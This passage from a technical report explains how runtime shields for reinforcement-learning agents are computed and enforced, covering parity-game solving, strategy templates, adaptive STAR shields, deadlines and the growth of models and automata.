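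This does not explain much about parity games, because the translation produces rewards that differ by factors of n, n² and so on, and noise of any useful size would swamp the rewards for lower priorities. Asadi and colleagues also point to a lower bound that rules out a similar result for policy iteration on MDPs.

### A polynomial-time algorithm

*Attractors Is All You Need* had already announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games in November 2025. It describes a way to remove attractors one after another so that the winner of each removed region is settled immediately, with a total time of O(n²(n + m)). Zielonka's algorithm cannot settle the winner immediately. In the robot's game, it sets c aside in the first step but determines who wins there only at the end. Later papers have not treated the question as closed. Eleven months after the announcement, Soleymani and Farina still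 cited the quasipolynomial result of 2017 as what was known about parity games.

Parity games can now be solved in polynomial time. On 28 November 2026, Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in a more general class, zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, either chance or one of two players with opposite interests makes each move, and both players see the whole state. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) explains that these games are equivalent to simple stochastic games up to polynomial-time translations. Parity and mean-payoff games also translate into simple stochastic games, so the algorithm can be used to solve both. A month before Kalai's report, Asadi and colleagues had called it a major open question whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time.

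One older hope was to find a polynomial-time algorithm through linear programming. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* recalls that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time, provided the algorithm was combinatorial in a sense that covers many pivoting methods. The simplex method, the best-known pivoting method, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polyhedron. Huiberts explains that OpenAI's refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture rules out a polynomial bound for any version that visits only exact corners, because on some polyhedra even the shortest path is too long.

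### What polynomial time changes for shields

The new algorithm makes no difference to shields that model the environment as an MDP and require success with probability 1, because parity objectives in that setting could already be solved in polynomial time.

It also changes little for games with few priorities. Zielonka's algorithm was already polynomial for any fixed d, so at four priorities the exponent is what matters. A polynomial bound can still be impractical. For a million vertices and two million edges, the n²(n + m) bound in *Attractors Is All You Need* is 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 95 years at a billion steps per second. Solving a parity game by translating it into a stochastic game would also require a larger graph and very large numbers. A recursive solver that usually finishes quickly remains the better first choice.

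Games with many priorities could benefit more, because their worst-case time no longer has to grow faster than every polynomial. But Calude and colleagues cite Schewe's argument that d is much smaller than n in many applications, often exponentially smaller. When d is large, the automaton translated from the logic is often enormous too, and a polynomial algorithm still has to read the whole product. Streett games with many pairs do not become easy either, because converting them to parity games can enlarge the graph by a factorial factor.

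The clearest theoretical gain is for models with both chance and an adversary, when the designer accepts some risk. In the warehouse with the unreliable door and the forklift driver, for example, a shield might have to keep the probability of success above 0.95. Before November, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for computing the exact success probabilities in such a game. In practice a designer would probably still try an iterative method first, and *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* adapts one to this case.

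### From a winning region to a strategy

For a parity objective, knowing the winning region is not enough to determine which actions a shield should allow, because the robot can stay at the workbench forever and lose without leaving the region.

Finding a winning strategy can be as hard as finding the winning region. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) prove this for mean-payoff games in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*. Even when the value of every vertex is known, computing optimal strategies is as hard as solving the game, up to polynomial factors. Knowing an optimal strategy for one player does not make it easier to find one for the other. They credit Friedmann with the corresponding result for parity games, which holds even when one player is known to win from every vertex.

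With a polynomial-time solver, recovering a winning strategy also takes polynomial time, but it may require many calls to the solver. A simple method removes one of the agent's edges, solves the game again, and restores the edge if the winning region has shrunk, repeating until each of the agent's winning vertices has one edge left. A graph with a million agent edges could require a million solves, which would take more than 11 days at one second each.

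A solver can avoid this problem by keeping enough information to recover a strategy. For mean-payoff games, Dorfman and Zwick note that optimal strategies are easy to read off from the values and a second set of numbers, called potentials, which rank vertices that have the same value. Zielonka's algorithm and priority promotion can record a strategy as they run by storing the edge that brings each agent vertex into one of the agent's attractors. A designer choosing a solver for a shield should therefore check that it outputs strategies as well as winning regions.

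Even then, the solver returns only one strategy out of many. For the robot, that strategy is "go to the door" at the hall and "return" at the workbench. A shield that enforced these choices would never let the robot go to work, although the specification allows any amount of work as long as the robot keeps charging or eventually stops.

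## How can a shield enforce that something keeps happening?

A shield that only keeps the robot inside the winning region lets it work forever without charging, while one that enforces the solver's strategy never lets it work. The robot needs a shield that lets it work for any finite time but makes it keep going back to the door.

The specification is again "never fall, and visit the charger infinitely often". Each push succeeds with probability 1/2, so pushing infinitely often is enough.

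### Why a list of allowed actions is not enough

The table of allowed actions that works for safety fails at the workbench, because it must either forbid "stay" altogether or allow it forever.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) showed in *Permissive strategies* that this problem affects almost every game beyond safety. They proved that if a game has a largest (maximally permissive) winning strategy, that strategy is to stay in the winning region, and the game is effectively a safety game.

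For the robot, the proof starts by changing any winning strategy so that the robot may first stay at the workbench N times. The new strategy still wins, because a finite delay does not affect what happens infinitely often. A largest winning strategy would have to allow N stays for every N, so it could never forbid another stay. It would therefore let the robot stay forever, which means it would not be winning.

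Some shields only keep the goal reachable. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes such a shield for the GR(1) fragment, which blocks actions that lead into loops from which the agent can no longer reach its goals. For the robot, this kind of shield would block the ramp and leave everything else to the policy. That is enough if the policy always gives every remaining action at least some fixed probability, because the robot then visits every state of its end component infinitely often, but the shield would not correct a policy that has learned to stay at the workbench with probability 1.

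### Enforcing one strategy or limiting the delay

The simplest way to guarantee liveness is to enforce the solver's strategy. If the policy chooses the workbench on nine out of ten visits to the hall, the shield overrides it on those nine. The robot charges once every five steps on average.

A counter gives the policy more freedom. Bernet and colleagues convert a parity game into a safety game by counting how long the run has gone without progress. For the robot, the counter goes up at every vertex except "push" and returns to zero at "push". Exceeding the limit counts as a failure, which an ordinary safety shield can prevent.

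The limit comes from the size of the graph. Without the ramp, the robot's game has ten vertices, nine of which are not "push". Under a memoryless winning strategy, the run can visit at most nine vertices between two pushes, because a longer run would repeat a vertex and could then loop forever without a push. A limit of nine therefore allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy allows. After a failed push, the robot has time to go to the workbench, stay once and come back. After a successful push, it must also leave the charger, so it has time to visit the workbench but not to stay there.

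Higher limits are also correct. With a limit of 1,000, the robot can stay almost 500 times after a failed push, because each stay adds two vertices to the count. The designer has to choose a limit, and a higher one always allows more.

A general parity objective needs a counter for each odd priority. The counter for priority p goes up when p occurs and resets when a higher priority occurs. If it is already full, the construction adds 1 to the counter for the next higher odd priority instead, as when carrying a digit in addition. The run fails when there is no higher counter left to carry into. With nₚ vertices of each odd priority p, the safety game has about

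$$n \cdot (n_1+1)(n_3+1)(n_5+1)\cdots$$

vertices, which is exponential in the number of odd priorities.

The shield needs to store only one number for each vertex, the highest count at which the robot can still push in time, because if the robot can do so with a count of 4, it can also do so with a count of 3. For the workbench this number is 4. The shield allows an action only if the new count is no higher than the number stored for the next vertex. With several odd priorities, the shield compares the counters like the digits of a number, so one combined value per vertex is still enough. Bernet and colleagues compute these values in O(n^(d/2+1)) time and O(nd log n) space, which for a Büchi objective means O(n²) time.

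Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012) point out in *Down the Borel Hierarchy* that such a shield allows more than the memoryless strategies. It allows every strategy that prevents any odd priority p from occurring more than nₚ times without a higher priority in between. They also extend the construction to Muller games. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) instead measure permissiveness numerically, by the average number or weight of the moves that a strategy blocks.

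The main drawback of a counter is that it intervenes abruptly. The shield leaves the policy alone until the limit is close, then takes over completely until the next push, even if that interrupts something valuable the policy was doing.

### Strategy templates

A strategy template avoids choosing a limit. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe infinitely many winning strategies at once with three kinds of local rule:

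- Unsafe edges: the agent must never use them. For the robot, "take the ramp" is unsafe.
- Co-live edges: the agent may use them only finitely often. If the charger loses power and the robot must eventually stop working, "go to the workbench" and "stay" are co-live.
- Live groups: if a run visits the starting states of a group infinitely often, it must also use at least one edge of the group infinitely often. With a working charger, the robot has one live group containing "go to the door" at the hall and another containing "return" at the workbench.

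The robot's template lets it stay at w ten times, a thousand times, or once on the first visit, twice on the second and so on. No counter with a fixed limit allows all of these delays. The template excludes staying forever, because the robot would then visit w infinitely often but use "return" only finitely often.

The solver finds the live groups by working backwards from the targets. It starts with the set of targets and adds every vertex from which the run must reach that set, whatever either player does. It then finds the agent vertices with an edge into the set, makes those edges a live group, adds the vertices to the set, and repeats. With "push" as the target, the solver adds the door first, then the hall and then the workbench, each of these two with its own live group.

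For a parity objective, the solver follows Zielonka's algorithm. If the highest priority is even and the opponent wins nowhere in the rest of the graph, the solver adds live groups that lead to that priority. If the highest priority is odd, the solver looks for a region where the agent can win without visiting that priority. It then adds live groups that lead into that region and marks the agent's edges out of it as co-live.

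The worst-case time remains the same as for the classical algorithms, at O(nm) for Büchi objectives and about nᵈ for parity objectives. The agent can extract a single strategy in O(m) time by dropping the unsafe and co-live edges and cycling through the remaining edges at each vertex.

A template can still exclude some winning strategies. Suppose the hall also has a side corridor, where another machine either carries the robot to the charger or sends it back to the hall. The robot can win by trying the corridor first and using a guaranteed route only after being sent back. But if the machine always carries it to the charger, the robot visits the hall infinitely often without ever using a guaranteed route, which breaks the live-group rule. Anand and colleagues mention an older kind of template that captures every winning strategy, but it is more complicated and takes longer to compute.

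For models with chance, *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) shows how to compute templates that guarantee success with probability 1. The method converts the model into an ordinary two-player game, so it loses the speed advantage of MDPs and has a worst-case bound of about (nd)ᵈ.

For a Büchi objective in an MDP, the conversion is unnecessary. Once MEC decomposition has produced the winning region, a breadth-first search backwards from the targets sorts the region's states into layers by distance. In each layer, the safe actions that can lead one layer closer form a live group. If the run uses a live group infinitely often, it moves one layer closer infinitely often with probability 1. The same argument applies to each layer, so the run visits a target infinitely often. The search takes O(m) time, so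 the template adds little to the time needed to solve the MDP.

### STARs: adjusting the policy's probabilities

A template still doesn't determine what the robot should do on its next step, because no single step can violate a live-group rule. Anand and colleagues' *Follow the STARs* solves this with Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which gradually change the policy's action probabilities. For each co-live action a, a STAR counts how many times the agent has used it (c_a). For each live group H, it counts how many times the agent has visited the group's starting states since last using one of the group's actions (c_H).

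If the policy gives action a probability μ(a), the shield computes the weight

$$w(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \max(0,\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a) & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to live group } H \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, sets any weight at or below a threshold θ to zero, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ controls how quickly the shield increases its pressure, and an operator can change it while the system is running. Because of the threshold, the weights of the alternatives to a live action eventually drop to zero, which forces the policy to take a live action.

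Suppose the robot's policy at the workbench is to stay with probability 0.98, return with probability 0.01 and take the ramp with probability 0.01. With θ = 0.01, the shield has the following effect:

| γ | Probability of returning after 10 stays | Average stays per visit | Maximum stays per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (safety only) | 1% | 98 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 2% | 31 | about 97,000 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 4 | about 970 |

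Even at γ = 0.1, the policy is almost unaffected on arrival, when the probability of returning is still 1%. The pressure builds up only if the robot stays, and it resets once the robot returns. The maximum is far above the average, so it is of little use for predicting typical behaviour. Anand and colleagues prove that, in a template with only live groups, no count can exceed

$$K = \max\left(1,\ \frac{1/\theta - 1}{\gamma}\right)$$

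which is 990 for γ = 0.1. For co-live actions the limit is about 1/γ uses, after which the weight is zero for good.

### What STARs guarantee

A shielded run that starts in the winning region is guaranteed to satisfy the specification. The guarantee covers every such run if the designer computed the template against an adversary, and holds with probability 1 if the designer computed it for a random environment. For the robot with its random door, only the probability-1 guarantee is possible.

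The guarantee assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible in the model, though not their probabilities, and that γ and θ are both positive. It also assumes that the policy gives every action a positive probability. A deterministic policy can meet this condition if the designer first adds a small amount to each action's probability.

The formula implies two precautions. The threshold should be below 1 divided by the number of actions, since otherwise the shield could remove all of them. Anyone who adjusts γ at runtime should keep it above a fixed minimum, because if γ shrank as fast as the counts grew, the pressure would never build up.

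Anand and colleagues also prove that the shield can interfere very little. For any history length and any tolerance ε, small enough values of γ and θ ensure that the shield lowers the probability of each history of that length that could still lead to success by less than ε. If the template has only live groups, the average difference between the shielded and unshielded action probabilities can also be made arbitrarily small.

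Similar results hold for rewards. If all states are winning, a suitable shield reduces discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight, by less than ε. A similar result for average reward per step also requires the whole model to be a good end component, in which the agent can keep moving between all states and succeed. The robot satisfies this condition in {h, d, c, w}. The condition might fail if the highest rewards were in a room the robot could never leave, because the shield would have to keep it out.

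These results are limited because a small γ reduces interference mainly by postponing enforcement. The shield can leave the first million steps almost unchanged, and the robot may not charge at all in that time.

### Changed specifications and broken actuators

Templates are easy to combine because their rules are local. When a new objective arrives, the designer computes a template for it alone and adds its rules to the existing ones. The rules conflict if some state has only unsafe or co-live actions left, or if they exclude every action in a live group at one of the group's starting states. The algorithm then requires the run to visit the conflicting states only finitely often and recomputes the templates.

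This method can miss solutions. A template commits the agent to one way of meeting an objective, which may conflict with a new objective even if another way would satisfy both. In their 2023 work, Anand and colleagues tested how often this happens by running PeSTel, their template solver, on more than 1,400 games adapted from the reactive synthesis competition. PeSTel found the complete winning region in every game it finished within the ten-second limit. When objectives arrived one at a time, it took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for GenZiel, a complete solver that had to start again each time. When all objectives were known in advance, PeSTel was faster than GenZiel on 93% of the games, but its average time was higher, at 60 milliseconds compared with 47. The random objectives in these games may conflict less often than those real operators add.

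The update is valid only if the run is in the winning region of the combined objectives at the time of the update. Many robots meet this condition because they can retrace their steps to any important location. The STARs experiments only added objectives that met the condition in this way, so they do not show how well the shield works when an update shrinks the winning region.

A permanently broken action becomes an unsafe edge. If this causes no conflict, the old template remains valid and the game doesn't need to be solved again. Checking for a conflict takes linear time. Anand and colleagues disabled random edges in over 200 games, and most had no conflict even with 30% of the edges disabled. Real faults are less random, since a failed motor can disable the same movement everywhere at once.

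If "return" breaks, a conflict arises because "return" is the only action in the workbench's live group. The template must then be recomputed, which marks "go to the workbench" as unsafe, but no shield can help a robot that is already at the workbench.

An intermittent fault is less serious. If "return" sometimes fails but is available on infinitely many visits, the robot can stay until it works again. The original template still guarantees success, as long as every state has an action that is always available and neither unsafe nor co-live. At the workbench, "stay" meets this condition.

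### Experiments with STARs

Anand and colleagues tested STARs in three simulated environments. In one of them, FactoryBot, a robot moves through a grid with walls, reward zones and a region it must visit infinitely often. They generated 383 square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells, trained a policy for average reward alone, and ran the shielded robot for 100,000 steps in each. The rewards were close to the required region in 194 grids and far from it in the other 189.

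As γ increased, the robot visited the region more often and earned less reward. The change was steeper in the grids where the region was far from the rewards, because each visit left less time to earn them.

The comparison method added small random changes to the policy instead of using a template. Random behaviour satisfies this kind of objective with probability 1, for the same reason that made every state of an end component recur, but the robot mostly wandered and reached the region by accident. At similar levels of reward, STARs produced far more visits, and the random method could not raise the frequency beyond a very low level. However, the random method is a weak baseline. The most similar earlier liveness shield, by Avni and colleagues, has a fixed enforcement parameter, and its tool was not publicly available for comparison.

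The largest test used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together. The added requirement was to make soups from certain recipes infinitely often. The game graphs had from 68,000 to 2.2 million states, and computing the shield took about an hour on a 32-core machine with up to 256 GB of memory. This is practical because the shield is computed once, before deployment. An hour for 2.2 million states is only about 600 states a second, which suggests that an implementation faster than the Python prototype could handle much larger graphs. But the recipe requirements are Büchi objectives, so the test provides little evidence about objectives with many priorities.

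In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad in a random position. The researchers trained a policy to land safely anywhere and built the shield from a grid of 60 × 60 cells. The grid records only horizontal and vertical position, while the real simulation has eight continuous dimensions. They ran 200 trials with each setup:

| Shield | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
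|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The large improvement over the safety shield shows that STARs can help control the spacecraft by steering it towards a goal, even with a crude model. However, the model doesn't predict the spacecraft's movements correctly, so none of the formal guarantees apply, and 13% of the landings missed the pad.

### What weak enforcement costs

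We can see how weak enforcement affects waiting times in a simpler shield with fixed probabilities. At each step, a robot at the workbench leaves with probability e. At the hall, it chooses the door with probability f and the workbench otherwise. T is the expected time from the hall to the charger.

With probability f, the robot spends two steps going to the door and pushing, and half the time it ends up back at the hall. With probability 1 − f, it spends one step going to the workbench and an average of 1/e steps there, counting the step back to the hall. So

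$$T = f\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}T\right) + (1-f)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{e} + T\right)$$

which gives

$$T = 4 + \frac{2(1-f)(1 + 1/e)}{f}$$

The next table counts each "stay" as a step of work and sets e = f.

| e = f | Average steps from the hall to the charger | Share of steps spent working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 202 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 802 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 20,002 | 98% |

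Reducing both probabilities from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the share of time spent working from 80% to 98% but makes the average wait about 100 times longer. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/(ef), because the robot must leave the workbench and then choose the door. If reaching a charger required ten such decisions in a row, weak enforcement at each would lengthen the wait far more. Anand and colleagues' best general lower bound on how often STARs visit the target similarly shrinks by a factor of K for each extra layer of live groups. The bound also applies only to sure winning, so it doesn't cover the random door.

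Uneven enforcement works better here. With f = 0.5 and e = 1/98, the average wait is still 202 steps, but the robot spends 96% of its time working. It makes a few long visits to the workbench instead of many short ones, so it spends less time walking. STARs apply a single γ to all live groups, and a designer who knows the layout might do better with a separate value for each group.

Some waits are also much longer than average. With e = f = 0.1, a little under 1% last more than 1,000 steps. Waits this long should be rarer under STARs, because the pressure increases with every missed opportunity.

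### Is a guarantee without a deadline worth having?

One objection to liveness shields is that a guarantee with no deadline may be worthless in practice. The robot could go a week without charging and still not violate "visit the charger infinitely often", even though its battery would have run out days earlier.

The objection is weaker for sure winning, which already provides a bound. In a game with n vertices, a memoryless winning strategy for a Büchi objective visits a target at least once every n steps, for the same reason that the counter's limit was correct. STARs also have a finite bound in this setting, but it may be too large to be useful.

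A designer can also put the time limit into the specification. *Random Games* (Horn, 2008) studies finitary parity and Streett games, which add a universal bound to the usual conditions. If the designer fixes the number of steps, the requirement becomes an ordinary safety property.

No shield can guarantee that the robot charges by a deadline, but the designer can set a deadline for pushing the door. Suppose the robot must push at least once every 20 steps. It then pushes at least 20 times in any 400 steps, and the probability that all of those pushes fail is at most about one in a million. The operator can plan around this figure if each push does have a 1/2 chance of opening the door, independently of the others.

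The deadline also works well on average. If the robot works for as long as it can before each push, it spends about 78% of its time working and charges once every 40 steps. With the randomised shield at e = f = 0.1, it worked about the same share of the time but charged only once every 203 steps. The deadline does better mostly because the robot walks less, making one long visit to the workbench between pushes instead of an average of nine shorter ones.

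Enforcing a deadline requires a larger automaton, which has to track the time since the last push. A deadline of 1,000 steps can make the product about 1,000 times larger. For a single deadline, the designer can avoid most of this growth by storing one number for each vertex, as in the counter construction. This no longer works with several independent deadlines, because being early for one does not make up for being late for another, so three deadlines of 100 steps each can make the product about a million times larger.

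A deadline is therefore better when the designer knows how long the system can wait and has only one or two such requirements. An unbounded guarantee makes more sense when there are many requirements or no natural time limit. Unbounded guarantees are also more useful with STARs than with a fixed shield, because the operator can raise γ when the battery runs low. Raising γ shortens the expected wait without a new computation, but anyone relying on this should measure the waiting times before deployment.

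## How large is the graph that has to be solved?

None of the running times so far depends on the number of parameters in the policy network, because the solver uses only the environment model and the specification.

The feasibility of computing a shield depends on the size of the product of the model and the specification automaton. Policy size matters only indirectly, because people tend to train very large policies for complicated tasks, which usually also need a large model.

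### States multiply

A model has a state for every combination of its variables' values, so each new variable multiplies the number of states. Adding agents is the quickest way to make a model too large.

Suppose several robots move simultaneously on a floor of 100 cells. Each has five moves (four directions or waiting), and the specification automaton has ten states. With three robots, the product has 100³ × 10 = 10⁷ states. Each state has 5³ = 125 combined moves, which makes 1.25 billion edges if every combined move has a single outcome. The table assumes ten million edges per second instead of the billion steps per second used so far, which would be optimistic here because a solver spends much of its time waiting for memory on graphs of this size.

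| Robots | States | Edges | Linear time | Quadratic time (n²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | under 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 0.25 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 10 million | 1.25 billion | 2 minutes | 116 days |
| 4 | 1 billion | 625 billion | 17 hours | 3,200 years |
| 5 | 100 billion | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 year | 32 million years |

Each extra robot multiplies the number of edges by 500. A linear-time algorithm such as the safety attractor takes about two minutes for three robots and about a year for five. A cluster of computers could share the computation for five robots, but adding a sixth would increase the total computing time to 500 years.

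The quadratic column gives worst-case times and counts only the states as vertices. If every combined move also needs its own environment vertex, as in the charging robot's game graph, the graph for three robots has 1.26 billion vertices and the bound rises from 116 days to about 5,000 years.

The solver can save memory by working out each edge from the movement rules when it needs it, since storing all the edges for five robots would take more than a petabyte. The attractor computation then has to store one counter per state, or about 200 GB at two bytes each, which fits on a large server.

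If the robots are interchangeable and the specification treats them alike, the solver can also record only which cells are occupied, not which robot is in each. Five robots in different cells then have about 75 million arrangements instead of roughly 10 billion, which cuts the time from a year to about three days. This reduction disappears if the robots have different jobs.

Growth of this kind has stopped real computations. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute one shield for a line of three cars. The front car drives unpredictably, and each of the other two must keep a gap of 0 to 200 metres to the car ahead. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second in steps of 2, giving about 16 speeds per car. With 200 lengths per gap, there are roughly 160 million states. They stopped the computation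 after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. By the same count, a line of ten cars has more than 10³² states.

### How large the automaton can get

The other factor in the product is the specification automaton. A linear temporal logic formula may need a deterministic automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, so a short rule can produce a huge graph even if the model is tiny.

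Suppose people register codes of n bits with the robot over time. At a single later check, someone presents a code, and it must match one that was registered before. If b₁ to bₙ are the bits of the current code, the rule is

$$\mathsf{F}\Big(\text{register} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(b_i \leftrightarrow \mathsf{F}(\text{check} \wedge b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Each additional bit adds one short clause, but a deterministic automaton has to store the whole set of registered codes, because any two different sets give different answers for at least one code. With n bits there are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets, which is 256 for three bits, 65,536 for four and about 4 billion for five.

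Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic (constructing a controller that satisfies a formula against any environment) is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means it can be solved in doubly exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved in that time. Some of those problems provably take more than exponential time, so synthesis does too. This lower bound is unconditional, unlike the conditional bounds that lost their support in October 2026. The polynomial-time algorithm for parity games doesn't contradict it, because that algorithm is polynomial in the size of the game, which may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

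### Smaller automata for MDPs

When outcomes are probabilistic, the automaton does not have to be fully deterministic. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton may make nondeterministic choices at first, but it must be deterministic once it enters the part containing its accepting states.

For the rule "eventually stop going to the workbench", the automaton starts in a waiting state and can jump at any point to an accepting state, where any further visit makes it reject. The jump represents a guess that the robot has made its last visit. In the product, the jump is an extra action for the robot. The robot can safely take it once it has reached an end component without the workbench, because it can then stay away for good. The objective is now Büchi, so one MEC decomposition is enough, whereas a parity objective might need several.

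Some guesses make the product understate the probability of success. An automaton for the code rule could guess, when someone registers a code, that this code will come up at the check. It would then need to remember only that code, which takes about 34 states for five bits. But suppose people register two codes and the check later uses one of them at random. The rule is certain to hold, but the guess is right only half the time, so the product would show a success probability of 1/2.

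An automaton is good for MDPs if, in its product with any MDP, the agent can achieve the same probability of success as under the original specification. All deterministic automata qualify, and so do limit-deterministic automata built by suitable constructions. Such a construction turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with N states into a limit-deterministic one with at most about 4ᴺ states, or 1,024 for N = 5. The bound for Piterman's deterministic parity automaton is 750,000 for the same N. The limit-deterministic bound is lower because that automaton only has to record which of a few conditions each of the N states is in, while the parity automaton also has to track an order among the states.

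These automata do not generally work against an adversary. Suppose an adversary can carry the robot to the workbench once, at any time. The robot is certain to stop visiting the workbench eventually, but the adversary can wait for the automaton to jump and then use its one move, so the automaton rejects. These automata also do not remove the worst case for MDPs, since deciding whether an agent can satisfy a temporal formula with probability 1 is 2EXPTIME-complete for MDPs too.

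### What synthesis tools can solve

Typical specifications are much easier than the worst case, which would make synthesis infeasible for all but the shortest formulas. The best evidence comes from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools. Its main track gives each tool a temporal formula and lists of the environment's and the system's signals. The tool must build a circuit that satisfies the formula or show that none exists. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, reported that more tools were solving more of the benchmarks every year.

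In 2025 the track had 1,586 specifications, with an hour and 160 GB of memory for each. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of them (82%), and SemML solved 1,295. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, then compared an improved SemML with its rivals on 1,585 specifications from the same set, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Produced a circuit or a proof that none exists |
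|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

SemML 2.0 succeeds so often partly because it avoids building the whole automaton. It builds one part, checks whether that is enough to decide the game, and builds more if not. It uses a small machine-learning model to suggest which choices to explore first. Bad suggestions slow the solver but cannot make the answer wrong, because the solver still has to find a winning strategy.

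The benchmark set is uneven, though. Every tool solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, while 128 others were not solved by any tool. Many entries are also versions of one another. For example, a rule for detecting when every client has finished a job appears ten times, with different numbers of clients, up to 27. A success rate of almost 90% therefore doesn't mean that a designer's next specification has a 90% chance of being solved.

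The results are less encouraging for shields. Partial exploration works well for a controller, which needs only one winning strategy, because the solver can ignore any state that strategy never visits. A shield has to cover every state the policy may reach within the winning region, which can be most of the graph. However, SemML's solver returns a set of correct choices in each state it has explored, so its output is closer to a shield than a finished circuit would be. The benchmarks also describe the environment entirely in the formula. A shield usually has a separate environment model as well, and the number of states in that model multiplies the number in the automaton.

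Language models now solve more of these specifications than the dedicated tools. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues removed all names and comments from the 1,586 specifications and asked a language model to write each circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker then either proved the circuit correct or returned a run that broke the specification, in which case the language model tried again. If no circuit could meet the specification, the language model had to write an environment strategy that proved it.

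GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 (92%) after two rounds of corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 1,193 to 1,355. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123, so it was probably reasoning through the problems rather than recalling solutions from its training data.

This method avoids solving the game by checking one proposed circuit, which is much easier than searching for a strategy. It also worked almost as well on the harder task of writing a single design for any number of clients, although the checker could test such a design only for particular numbers of clients. A language model could perhaps propose a strategy template for a checker to verify in the same way. But Schmitt and colleagues tested only single controllers, and a permissive shield has to be correct for many more behaviours.

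### Writing the specification in GR(1)

A designer can avoid the doubly exponential automaton by using a restricted logic. The most common choice for games is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has safety rules that relate each state to the next, plus a liveness condition of the form

$$(\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,p_a) \rightarrow (\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,q_b)$$

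If each of the *a* assumptions about the environment holds infinitely often, the agent must achieve each of its *b* goals infinitely often. For example, a warehouse robot might have to keep visiting three loading bays as long as the forklift keeps leaving the aisle.

The solver works directly on the values of the variables and needs no translation from temporal logic. Solving the game takes O(abnm) time in the worst case, so adding a fourth loading bay raises the bound by a third. The controller needs little memory, mainly to record which goal to pursue next.

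Some rules don't fit this form. "Eventually stop going to the workbench" cannot be a goal, because goals can only require something to recur. The door's fairness assumption is an implication, so it fits only because the whole objective simplified to "push infinitely often".

Other rules fit only if the designer adds variables. "Every request eventually gets a grant" needs a bit that records whether a request is pending. Each bit can double the number of states, so ten kinds of request, with one bit each, can make the graph 1,024 times larger. The code rule would need a bit for each of the 2ⁿ codes, so the graph would again grow doubly exponentially in n.

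GR(1) does not reduce the size of the model. For the three-robot graph with three assumptions and three goals, the worst-case bound is more than 350 years at ten million steps per second. As with Büchi games, a solver may need far fewer rounds than the bound allows, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

### Storing sets instead of states

A compact representation can make the detector for finished jobs much smaller. With 27 clients, an explicit automaton needs a separate state for every set of clients that might have finished so far, or 2²⁷ (about 134 million) states. An example circuit in *Natural Synthesis* stores the same information in a 27-bit register.

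Symbolic algorithms, such as those for MECs, use the same idea and represent sets of states with decision diagrams. Their running time is hard to predict because a diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests the variables, and a poor order can cancel the whole saving. Suppose a shield has to check whether two robots are in the same place, and each position takes 20 bits. If the diagram compares the positions bit by bit, it needs about 60 nodes. If it tests all the bits of one position before starting on the other, it needs a separate branch for every possible value of the first position, which takes about three million nodes.

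Some functions need an exponentially large diagram under every variable order. One is the middle bit of the product of two numbers, so a specification that involves multiplication is a poor candidate for this approach.

The polynomial running times in earlier sections assume a graph that lists every state. Chatterjee and colleagues note that planning problems become NP-complete when the model is described by its variables instead, and that researchers then concentrate on heuristics. In Bansal and Singh's tests, the fastest symbolic MEC algorithm finished fewer than half of the standard models within four minutes. Symbolic methods are worth trying on a model with a regular structure, but a designer can't know in advance whether they will work.

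### Leaving out what the specification ignores

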